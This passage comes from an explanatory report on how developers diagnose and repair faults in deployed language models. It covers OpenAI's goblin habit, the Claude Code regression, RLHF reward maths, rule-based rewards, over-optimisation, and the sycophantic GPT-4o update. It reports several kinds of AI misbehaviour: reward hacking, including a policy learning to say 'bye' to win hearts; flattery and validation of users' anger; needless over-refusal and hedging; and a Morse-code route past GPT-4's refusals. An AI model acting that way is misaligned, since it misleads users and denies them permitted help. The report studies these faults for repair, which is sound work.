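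Some critics called the repair superficial and argued that the real fault was a training process that OpenAI poorly understood. The criticism is fair to the instruction in Codex, which OpenAI itself presents as a mitigation. It is less fair to the changes in training, which addressed causes of the habit by dealing with a reward that favoured goblins and data full of them. OpenAI also says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour.

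Those changes dealt with one reward and a list of words, but left in place the process that let a reward for one personality affect all the others. Bogdanovici, a blogger, argues that this spread was predictable because all the personalities share the same weights, so training one changes the whole model. The first complaints were also about overfamiliarity, and an ingratiating tone is much harder to measure than the use of a rare, searchable word like "goblin". If the Nerdy reward also made the model too familiar, a filter for creature words would not fix that, and a falling goblin count would not show that the problem remained.

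A more general repair would stop rewards from affecting behaviour they weren't meant to change. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty whenever training moved the model away from its earlier behaviour under a reference prompt. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the models kept their gains in accuracy. Nobody has shown that this works on a model the size of GPT-5.5 with dozens of rewards.

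### When the weights are not at fault

When a model keeps bringing up one topic, training isn't always the cause. Mother Jones compares the goblins with the time Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification". If that explanation is right, the repair was to reverse the modification and restrict who could make another, and training on new preference pairs would not have helped.

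A better documented case concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude had become less capable. Willison (2026) concluded from the company's explanation that the complaints were justified but the models were not to blame. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to the surrounding software had caused the trouble:

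- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.
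- On 16 April, it added length limits to the system prompt, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls. It removed them on 20 April.

An early clue was that customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, were unaffected. They were using the same weights, so the fault had to be outside the weights. The search still took weeks. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug from Anthropic's staff.

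The company had added the length limits to the system prompt because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and it had seen no harm from them in several weeks of testing. Engineers later found the fault by ablation, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did and using a broader set of evaluations than they had run before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

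Removing one line at a time can miss faults that depend on a combination of lines. If either of two lines is enough to make answers worse, deleting only one changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. This was a practical concern, since Anthropic says the length limits caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt.

Anthropic's list of causes may also be incomplete. InfoQ (2026) reports that one Reddit user found the length instructions still in the prompt after the company's announcement. Others objected that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Anthropic's explanation did not cover this. These are users' claims, but they are specific enough for an engineer to check.

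If Anthropic had treated the complaints as a training problem, it might have collected transcripts of sessions where Claude seemed forgetful and retrained it to cope when its earlier reasoning was missing. The bug would have remained, and Claude might have learned to act confidently on reasoning it could no longer see.

### Choosing a repair

The table compares the main options. The speeds are approximate because they depend on the developer and on when the next training run begins. A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer with files and tools, where a model carries out tasks and earns rewards.

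| Repair | Speed | Reach | Likely side effects | Evidence that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Hours to days; about a day for GPT-4o | Everything that changed in the release | Users lose the improvements and get the old faults back | The failure began with one release, and the earlier version lacks it |
| System-prompt instruction | Hours | Only products that use the prompt | Quality may fall on other tasks, and the habit stays in the weights | The model follows the instruction in tests, and retraining would take too long |
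| Output filter | Days | Only responses that pass through the filter | It blocks some legitimate answers and misses failures in unfamiliar wording | The failure has a recognisable form and is costly enough to justify false alarms |
| Removal of a reward | The next training run, often weeks or months | Every behaviour that the reward encouraged | The model may lose the quality that the reward was meant to produce | The reward scores failures above comparable good responses |
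| Data filtering | The next training run | Habits that the removed examples taught | Useful examples disappear, and rewordings of the bad ones remain | The failure is common in the data, and a small trial without those examples reduces it |
| New demonstrations | Days to write, then a training run | Situations similar to the examples | The model copies the writers' quirks | The model almost never gives a good response, even over many attempts |
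| New preference pairs | Weeks to collect, then a training run | Responses that the reward model can now tell apart | The reward model may learn another shortcut, such as favouring refusals | The model sometimes responds well, but the reward model fails to prefer those responses |
| New training environments | Weeks or months | Long tasks that involve tools | The model may learn to exploit the environment's scoring | The failure appears only when the model acts over many steps |

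The choice between demonstrations and preference pairs depends on how often the model already responds well. Engineers can measure this by sampling a hundred responses to the failing prompt. If thirty are good, better preference pairs may be enough. If none are, reinforcement learning will have few, if any, good responses to reinforce, and someone should probably write demonstrations first.

It often makes sense to combine a quick repair with a slow one. Engineers can add an instruction to the prompt to limit the damage while they look for the cause, then remove it once a retrained model no longer needs it. Someone has to schedule the removal, or old instructions will build up in the prompt and may interfere with models they were never tested on. If the instruction is still there when engineers test the retrained model, they also can't tell whether the training worked.

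Filtering out words that have ordinary uses requires particular care. A filter that removed every mention of an animal from OpenAI's data would have deleted the mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate, and a model trained on the remaining data might have become worse at biology.

### Deciding which reports come first

No developer can investigate every report this thoroughly. Severity, frequency and reversibility are better guides to priority than the number of complaints.

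Models can do some of the sorting. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse. Such conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. The models explain what went wrong, rate its severity from 0 to 7, and group similar cases. In tests against human experts' labels, more capable models rated severity more accurately and found more of the real problems. Problems are rarer in real traffic than in the test set, so false alarms would make up a larger share of flagged cases in practice. The models identify only what went wrong in the conversation, so engineers still have to find the reward, data or prompt that caused it.

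Two of Sheahan's examples show why the ranking needs more than one measure. In one, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, until the user told it to stop. In the other, a user's ambiguous request for an Excel macro produced code that deleted entire rows, and the user reported losing all their data. Sheahan classes the macro as a minor violation of the Model Spec, but for the user it may have been a disaster. A workable procedure could run as follows:

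1. Check whether anyone can undo the harm. One credible report of serious, irreversible damage goes to the front, and staff apply a quick repair before they know the cause.
2. Rate severity by the worst consequence that could plausibly follow, including harm to people outside the conversation. Ignore how angry the user sounds.
3. Estimate frequency by searching logs or checking a random sample, not by counting reports.
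4. Sort the reports into a few bands of severity, then by frequency within each band. Multiplying the two would be misleading, because a severity of 6 is not simply twice as bad as a 3.
5. Group reports that may share a cause, and move the whole group up if one member is serious.

Under this procedure, engineers address the macro before the repeated questions, even if a thousand users complain about the questions and only one about the macro. A warning and an automatic backup could protect other users while engineers investigate why the model guessed instead of asking.

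Deadlines help keep difficult cases from sitting in a queue. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a process for disclosing unexpected model behaviour. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag an incident, and the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed deadline. These targets apply to disclosure, so a company could meet them all without repairing anything. Repairs need their own deadlines, with the shortest for irreversible harm.

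On severity alone, the goblin reports would have correctly ranked near the bottom in November 2025. But an odd habit that grows from one release to the next is a sign that something in training is reinforcing it, and the same fault may be reinforcing habits that are harder to spot. Even a low-ranked report of such a habit deserves quick checks, such as a word count broken down by product setting. OpenAI ran the word count in November but identified the connection to the Nerdy setting only after GPT-5.4, too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5.

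## Retraining the reward model and the policy on reported failures

Engineers might trace the Excel macro that deleted a user's rows to the reward model, which scores finished code above a question about what the user meant. They would have only one failed conversation, and training a large model on one conversation changes it very little. They would need to turn it into many training examples without teaching the model to ask for clarification on every request.

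### From one report to a training set

The engineers start by reproducing the failure. A policy can answer the same prompt in many ways, so they send it the user's request a hundred times. If 30 of the macros delete rows, that failure rate is a baseline for judging the retrained model. If none do, the report probably leaves out relevant context, such as an earlier message or the layout of the spreadsheet.

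Someone then describes the desired behaviour precisely enough for two labellers to reach the same verdict. "Be careful with data" is too vague. A better instruction is to ask one short question when "clear" could mean emptying cells or removing rows, and to write the code immediately when the meaning is plain. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* links some of the misbehaviour that remained after RLHF to vague instructions given to labellers.

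Next, the engineers reword the prompt, translate it, and move it to other settings where a wrong guess destroys something, such as a customer database or a folder of photographs. If every example involved a spreadsheet, the model might learn to be careful only with spreadsheets. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and labellers apply the written instruction to pick the better of two.

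The set also needs harmless look-alikes, prompts that resemble the failing one but call for a different response. If a user asks for a macro that deletes every row where column C is empty, the request needs no clarification, so labellers should prefer the code to a question. For GPT-4, OpenAI had its models rewrite requests for forbidden content into harmless prompts as similar as possible to the originals, and used a reward to discourage the policy from refusing them.

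The engineers then mix the new pairs with the old preference data and retrain the reward model on both, so that it retains what it learned from the old data. Finally, they retrain the policy with reinforcement learning, using the new reward model's scores.

### From a label to a changed policy

Reward models usually learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one response to the other:

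P( good response preferred ) = σ( r_good − r_bad )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss, −log σ( r_good − r_bad ), which is large when the reward model gives the labeller's choice a low probability.

If the destructive macro scores 1.5 and the clarifying question scores 0.5, the gap is −1. The reward model therefore gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(−1) = 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the question's score relative to the macro's. Once the gap reaches +1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Updates also become smaller, because their size is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which has fallen from 0.73 to 0.27, so pairs that the reward model already gets right have less effect on it than pairs it gets wrong.

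Lambert's formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective converts these scores into the probability of each response. If β = 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the odds of the macro against the question before the repair are exp( (1.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 ), or about 7.4 to 1. The policy therefore writes the destructive macro 88% of the time. With the gap between the scores reversed, it still writes the macro 12% of the time.

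How far the rate can fall depends partly on how strongly labellers agree. If they choose the question in 75% of comparisons, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of log 3, or 1.1, and more labels of the same kind won't widen it. With that gap, the best policy would still write the macro 10% of the time. To reach 1% with the same β, the gap would have to be 2.3, so labellers would have to choose the question in 91% of comparisons. The developer could lower β instead, but that would also increase the influence of every other error in the reward model.

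### Failures that training never samples

These percentages describe an ideal policy. Actual training adjusts the policy only through the responses the policy generates. A response it never generates receives no score, so training does not directly discourage it, however low the reward model would have scored it.

If the policy writes a destructive macro in one of every 10,000 responses to ambiguous requests, a training run could easily miss the failure. A run that samples eight responses to each of 500 such requests has a 67% chance (0.9999^4,000) of sampling no destructive macros. A service that handled a million such requests a day would produce about 100. Training on other responses may still make the failure rarer as a side effect, since all responses depend on the same weights. Engineers can make a run more likely to sample the failure by training on prompts that often provoke it, which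 is another reason to reproduce the failure carefully.

A reward can also reinforce a good response only if the policy produces it. OpenAI therefore added synthetic demonstrations of its preferred refusal style to GPT-4's supervised fine-tuning, so that the policy would produce such refusals during reinforcement learning.

### Which form of feedback teaches most

A failure report may contain only a thumbs-down, or it may explain the fault and supply a better answer. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) compared how much chatbots learned from these forms of feedback. Crowdworkers asked chatbots with internet access for help with tasks such as finding small hypoallergenic dogs, and rated each reply as good or bad. When a reply was bad, they described the problem in their own words and selected whether it lay in the search query, the use of the search results,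 or elsewhere. They then supplied a better query, the relevant passage or a better reply.

The team trained two chatbots of about three billion weights each, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different forms of this feedback. The table gives the share of replies that crowdworkers rated good. The DIRECTOR method uses ratings to adjust the probability of every token as the model writes.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
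|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written complaints | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Ratings, used to pick the best of several replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Ratings, used through DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the step that failed, plus ratings through DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Both chatbots learned more from corrections to the faulty step than from corrected replies. A corrected search query trains the part that failed, whereas a corrected reply leaves it unclear whether the search or the writing went wrong. Training SeeKeR on simple ratings with DIRECTOR helped it more than training it on corrected replies. Using the same ratings to pick the best of several replies worked less well, because that method fails whenever all the candidates are bad.

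The feedback was also useful for a much larger model. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion weights and trained partly on feedback about the small chatbots, gave good replies 64.8% of the time. OPT-175B, which is the same size but had only a few examples in its prompt, did so 43.0% of the time. BlenderBot 3 had also trained on other conversations, so the feedback explains only part of the difference. Xu and colleagues then retrained SeeKeR on a second round of feedback, collected from chatbots that had learned from the first. On unfamiliar tasks, its score for word overlap with good replies rose slightly, from 20.9 to 21.5.

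The most instructive feedback also took the most work. Xu and colleagues used paid crowdworkers, and they warn that asking ordinary users for this much detail might put them off. A developer will mostly receive ratings and complaints, so its own staff will have to work out which step failed.

### Rewards for particular rules

An overall preference combines many judgements, so a labeller may choose a helpful answer despite a fault that the developer is trying to remove. Researchers at DeepMind separated these judgements when they trained a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules for Sparrow, including "Do not offer financial advice". Some raters picked the best of several replies. Others received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded.

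The team trained preference reward models on the first set of judgements and a rule reward model on the second. The rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. The team trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning, using the sum of the preference and rule scores as the reward. As Sparrow improved, raters tested the new versions, and the team added their judgements to the training data.

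Specific questions produced better data. Agreement between two raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.53 when they judged whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 when they judged whether it was harmful in general. The rule model ranked a violating conversation above an acceptable one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier trained on the same conversations. With half the training data, the rule model reached 81%. A developer with only a few hundred examples of a failure may therefore do better to train a grader for that failure than to add the examples to a general category of bad answers.

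People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these subjects to protect raters' well-being. They also suspect that raters who judged only helpfulness, many of whom had never worked with the rules, sometimes rewarded violations.

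Specific rules also miss harms that their writers did not foresee. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where raters looked for harm in general, they found a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. Other faults are visible only across many answers. A chatbot that rarely mentions women when asked about notable scientists may never break the rule against stereotypes in any single answer. Reinforcement learning made Sparrow somewhat more biased on two tests. On Winogender, where 0 means balanced answers and 1 means always following the stereotype, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. On ambiguous questions in a test called BBQ, its average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, apparently in large part because the trained model answered less often that it didn't know.

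For GPT-4, OpenAI had a model do some of this grading. Copies of GPT-4, called rule-based reward models, classified each response against a written rubric, for example as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. Training rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Many of the prompts came from users who had consented to this use. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used the approach since GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. Staff can revise a rubric in an afternoon, while changing a labelling policy may require thousands of new labels.

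The rule-based score has to outweigh any opposing preference in the main reward model. In the macro example, the main reward model favours the macro by one point. A grader might give one point to the clarifying question and none to the macro, multiplied by a weight w, so the question's total lead is w − 1. A weight of 0.5 leaves the macro ahead, while a weight of 2 puts the question ahead by one point, as relabelling did. A large weight also magnifies the grader's mistakes. OpenAI calculated such weights for GPT-4 and rewrote some of the preference data that conflicted with its rules.

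GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but the two models differed in much more than this reward. Shane Jones, a software engineer, reported that GPT-4 still sometimes let users generate images with requests in Morse code that it refused in English.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In 2025, OpenAI applied a similar process to some of ChatGPT's most serious failures. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania, who may be considering suicide, or who rely on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships. The company wrote detailed guides to such conversations and to good and bad responses. More than 170 clinicians took part, some writing ideal responses and others rating responses from different models. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 further and released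 the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

The company measured the result in real use, through clinicians' ratings, and with an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Type of conversation | Fall in faulty responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in responses that clinicians rated undesirable, compared with GPT-4o | Responses that passed the automated test, August's GPT-5 and the update |
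|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians' figures cannot confirm the effect of this update, because GPT-4o was an older model that differed from the new one in many other ways. The 65% reduction for self-harm in real use also includes the effect of additional safeguards that OpenAI introduced during the same period. The other two figures for real use come closest to measuring the effect of the retraining alone.

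In the automated test, failures fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, from 73% of responses to 8%, and by 94% for emotional reliance. Both drops were larger than those in real use. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for the test, which left much room for improvement. It also used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to produce what the guides describe without improving as much in situations they don't cover.

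The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. If every response had a correct verdict, and all clinicians made independent mistakes at the same rate, 74% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time. They would then rate about 15% of even a perfect model's responses as undesirable.

Rare events are hard to measure in real use. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, indicate a possible emergency related to psychosis or mania. A detector that found 80 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages would also produce about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

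OpenAI's post has no results for conversations that merely resemble an emergency, such as a novelist's request for help with a delusional character. OpenAI did check everyday chats in 2026, when it added summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time. It found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries.

### Over-refusal and forgetting

Anthropic's early policies learned too much caution from their training data and referred mildly irritated users to therapists. An early version of GPT-4 also refused innocuous requests and hedged excessively. The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why this happens and why training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones prevents it.

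The reward model in the macro example could learn to give every clarifying question a fixed bonus, regardless of what the user asked for. If labellers prefer the question in 90% of the training pairs and the code in 10%, the best bonus is log 9, or about 2.2. This bonus reduces the average loss to 0.33, from 0.69 when the scores are equal. With an even split, no fixed bonus lowers the loss, so the reward model can improve only by learning to tell ambiguous requests from clear ones.

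Careful grading also helps. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) reports an F1 score of 97.1 for a policy trained with rule-based rewards and 91.7 for one trained with human feedback. F1 is high only if a model avoids both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Human labellers without precise instructions can produce data that makes a model overcautious or judgmental.

Retraining can also damage skills unrelated to the reported failure, a problem known as forgetting. OpenAI found this when InstructGPT got worse on public benchmarks. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at Meta, which trained five successive RLHF versions of the model as new human comparisons arrived in weekly batches. At first, each version learned only from answers sampled from the one before it, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming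 poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported a considerable improvement, although it gave no figures.

The decline in poetry was an unintended side effect of retraining, and a test of the behaviour being repaired would not have detected it. Including old data in retraining protects only the skills that data exercises, so if a developer keeps only a small random sample, the model may still lose skills that rarely appear in the data.

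### Pushing the reward model too far

Even if the new labels are all correct, a policy trained hard enough will learn to produce other responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, then trained policies against those. Because the large model could score any response, they could compare the smaller model's score, which the policy was trained to increase, with the large model's score, which represented the intended reward.

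This true reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

true reward = d · ( a − b · log d )

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that the team fitted to the data. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20. At a divergence of 148 it is back to zero, so all that training has produced a policy no better than the original.

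Training reward models on more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones did not. These reward models learned every preference from scratch, so one that is already trained might need fewer examples to correct a single fault. Still, a developer with 50 reports should write variations on them rather than train on the originals repeatedly.

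A stronger KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as ending training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the settings they used. Training directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging in place of humans.

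How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data supports it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit:

gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min{ K, log( 1 + 2pM ) } )

Here s is the standard deviation of true reward among responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6, so increasing K beyond 7.6 does not raise the limit above 3.9 standard deviations. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it to only 4.5.

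The derivation assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve, which is not true of real responses. But the predicted pattern also appeared when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion weights. The best true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M. They obtained these results by selecting or reweighting sampled responses, and have not tested the pattern with human labels or full policy training. If the pattern holds in those settings, a developer gains more from comparisons that bear directly on a reported failure, which raise p, than from another large batch of general comparisons.

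### What another round of labels repairs

New labels on the latest policy's answers can correct a reward model whose scores have drifted from human preferences. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Their policy had 410 million weights, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A separate reward model with seven billion weights supplied the labels. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

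When training took the first round's policy far from its starting point, its true reward fell below zero. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model each time kept a positive reward even at that distance, because the reward model had become more accurate about their answers. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

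The reward model's training data and the policy's starting point both made a large difference. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training the reward model on the comparisons from every round, rather than on only the latest ones or a sample that kept the total constant. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round was also safer than continuing from the latest policy. The continued policy over-optimised in the early rounds and never recovered, and its average true reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer who adds each patch to the previously patched model runs a similar risk. Restarting takes more computation and limits how far the policy can improve, but it removes faults that later training may be unable to undo.

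In this experiment, the labels were correct by definition, because the model that supplied them also set the standard for success. Human labellers can share a mistake, and new labels will then repeat it. If a macro silently swaps days and months in a column of dates, labellers who only read the code may prefer it to a correct but less tidy version in 70% of comparisons. The reward model will then score the faulty macro 0.85 higher, and with β = 0.5 and equal starting odds, the best policy will write it 84% of the time. Another 10,000 such labels would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. To change the result, the developer has to change how people judge the answers, for instance by having them run each macro on a test file and check the dates.

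## Using users' ratings and behaviour directly as reward

Developers can use a user's reaction to flag an answer for review or as a reward in training. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, an engineer can read the conversation, decide whether the user was right, and write a better answer. If the developer instead feeds the thumbs-down into training as a low reward, the policy learns to avoid whatever users reject and repeat whatever they like, whether or not they were right.

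Users supply ratings for free, in far greater numbers than paid labellers could, and on tasks they care about. Someone who runs a macro on their own spreadsheet may notice swapped dates that a labeller would miss. But using users' ratings and behaviour directly as reward also rewards the policy for anything that pleases users, including flattery and false claims of success.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

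OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

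Most checks before release had gone well. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, seemed to like it. The blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a later New York Times account of the decision, in which four employees said that users had preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

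The warnings came from people who had talked to the model. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH had felt off, and The Decoder reports that the team considered it too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to settle the matter. It went by the A/B test results, which it later called the wrong decision.

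Users complained after the release, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

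So users' reactions both contributed to the fault and exposed it. The thumbs ratings and the A/B test measured whether people liked an answer, and the flattering model scored better overall. An A/B test also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so a new version wins if 55% of users mildly prefer it and 45% find it repellent. In their complaints, users described what was wrong with the model, and staff could read and judge what they said.

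OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Its account includes no ablation, such as a training run without the user-feedback signal, so how much each factor contributed remains unknown. The tendency may also be older than the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when company leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person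 ever had.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good and nobody can measure the problem exactly. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce such updates in future, along with their known limitations.

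OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That helps only if the long-term measure distinguishes a useful product from one that people find hard to leave. HH had won partly because users came back. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, rejects time spent as a measure of success but still treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign of usefulness. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, in part because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day. A measure based on return visits would count all of them as satisfied, including any who had become dependent on the model.

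### How a second reward changes the winner

A small example shows how a useful signal can tip a model into flattery. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings carry a share w of the weight, the total is:

total reward = (1 − w) · primary reward + w · user rating

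The candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. They are equal when 0.8w = 0.3, so the flattering answer scores higher once user ratings carry more than 37.5% of the weight.

A weight below that threshold still has an effect. The last column of the table uses Lambert's formula for the best policy, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often.

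| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer's total | Flattering answer's total | How often the best policy flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 20% |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 73% |

With a weight of 20%, the candid answer is still comfortably ahead, but flattery has become about four times as common.

The example also shows how two changes that are harmless on their own can cause a problem together. Suppose the developer gives user ratings 30% of the weight. The candid answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. A colleague separately tests a new reward for up-to-date information, on which both answers score the same, and gives it 25% of the weight at the expense of the primary reward. In that test, which leaves out user ratings, the candid answer leads by 0.225. When the team combines the changes, user ratings keep their 30%, the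 new reward takes 25%, and the primary reward falls to 45%. The flattering answer now leads by 0.015, although each change passed its own test and the second has nothing to do with flattery. OpenAI has not published its weights, so this example only illustrates the kind of interaction it described.

### What Meta measured

Meta ran a similar experiment with real users and published the weights it used in the reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot, which the paper calls a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart, then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The reward for all three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety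 a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The gain in hearts at the lower weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%. Even at the higher weight, the gain was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million replies.

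The "bye" column shows a reward hack. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the policy learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes did so on every turn, even to a user who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

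However, these farewells explain little of the rise in hearts. If adding a "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the increase in such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts, which rose 28%. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone the team noticed when reading the replies. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

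The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. For future work, they suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. In the business-plan example, this rule could exclude the flattering answer regardless of its ratings.

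### Training on live coding sessions

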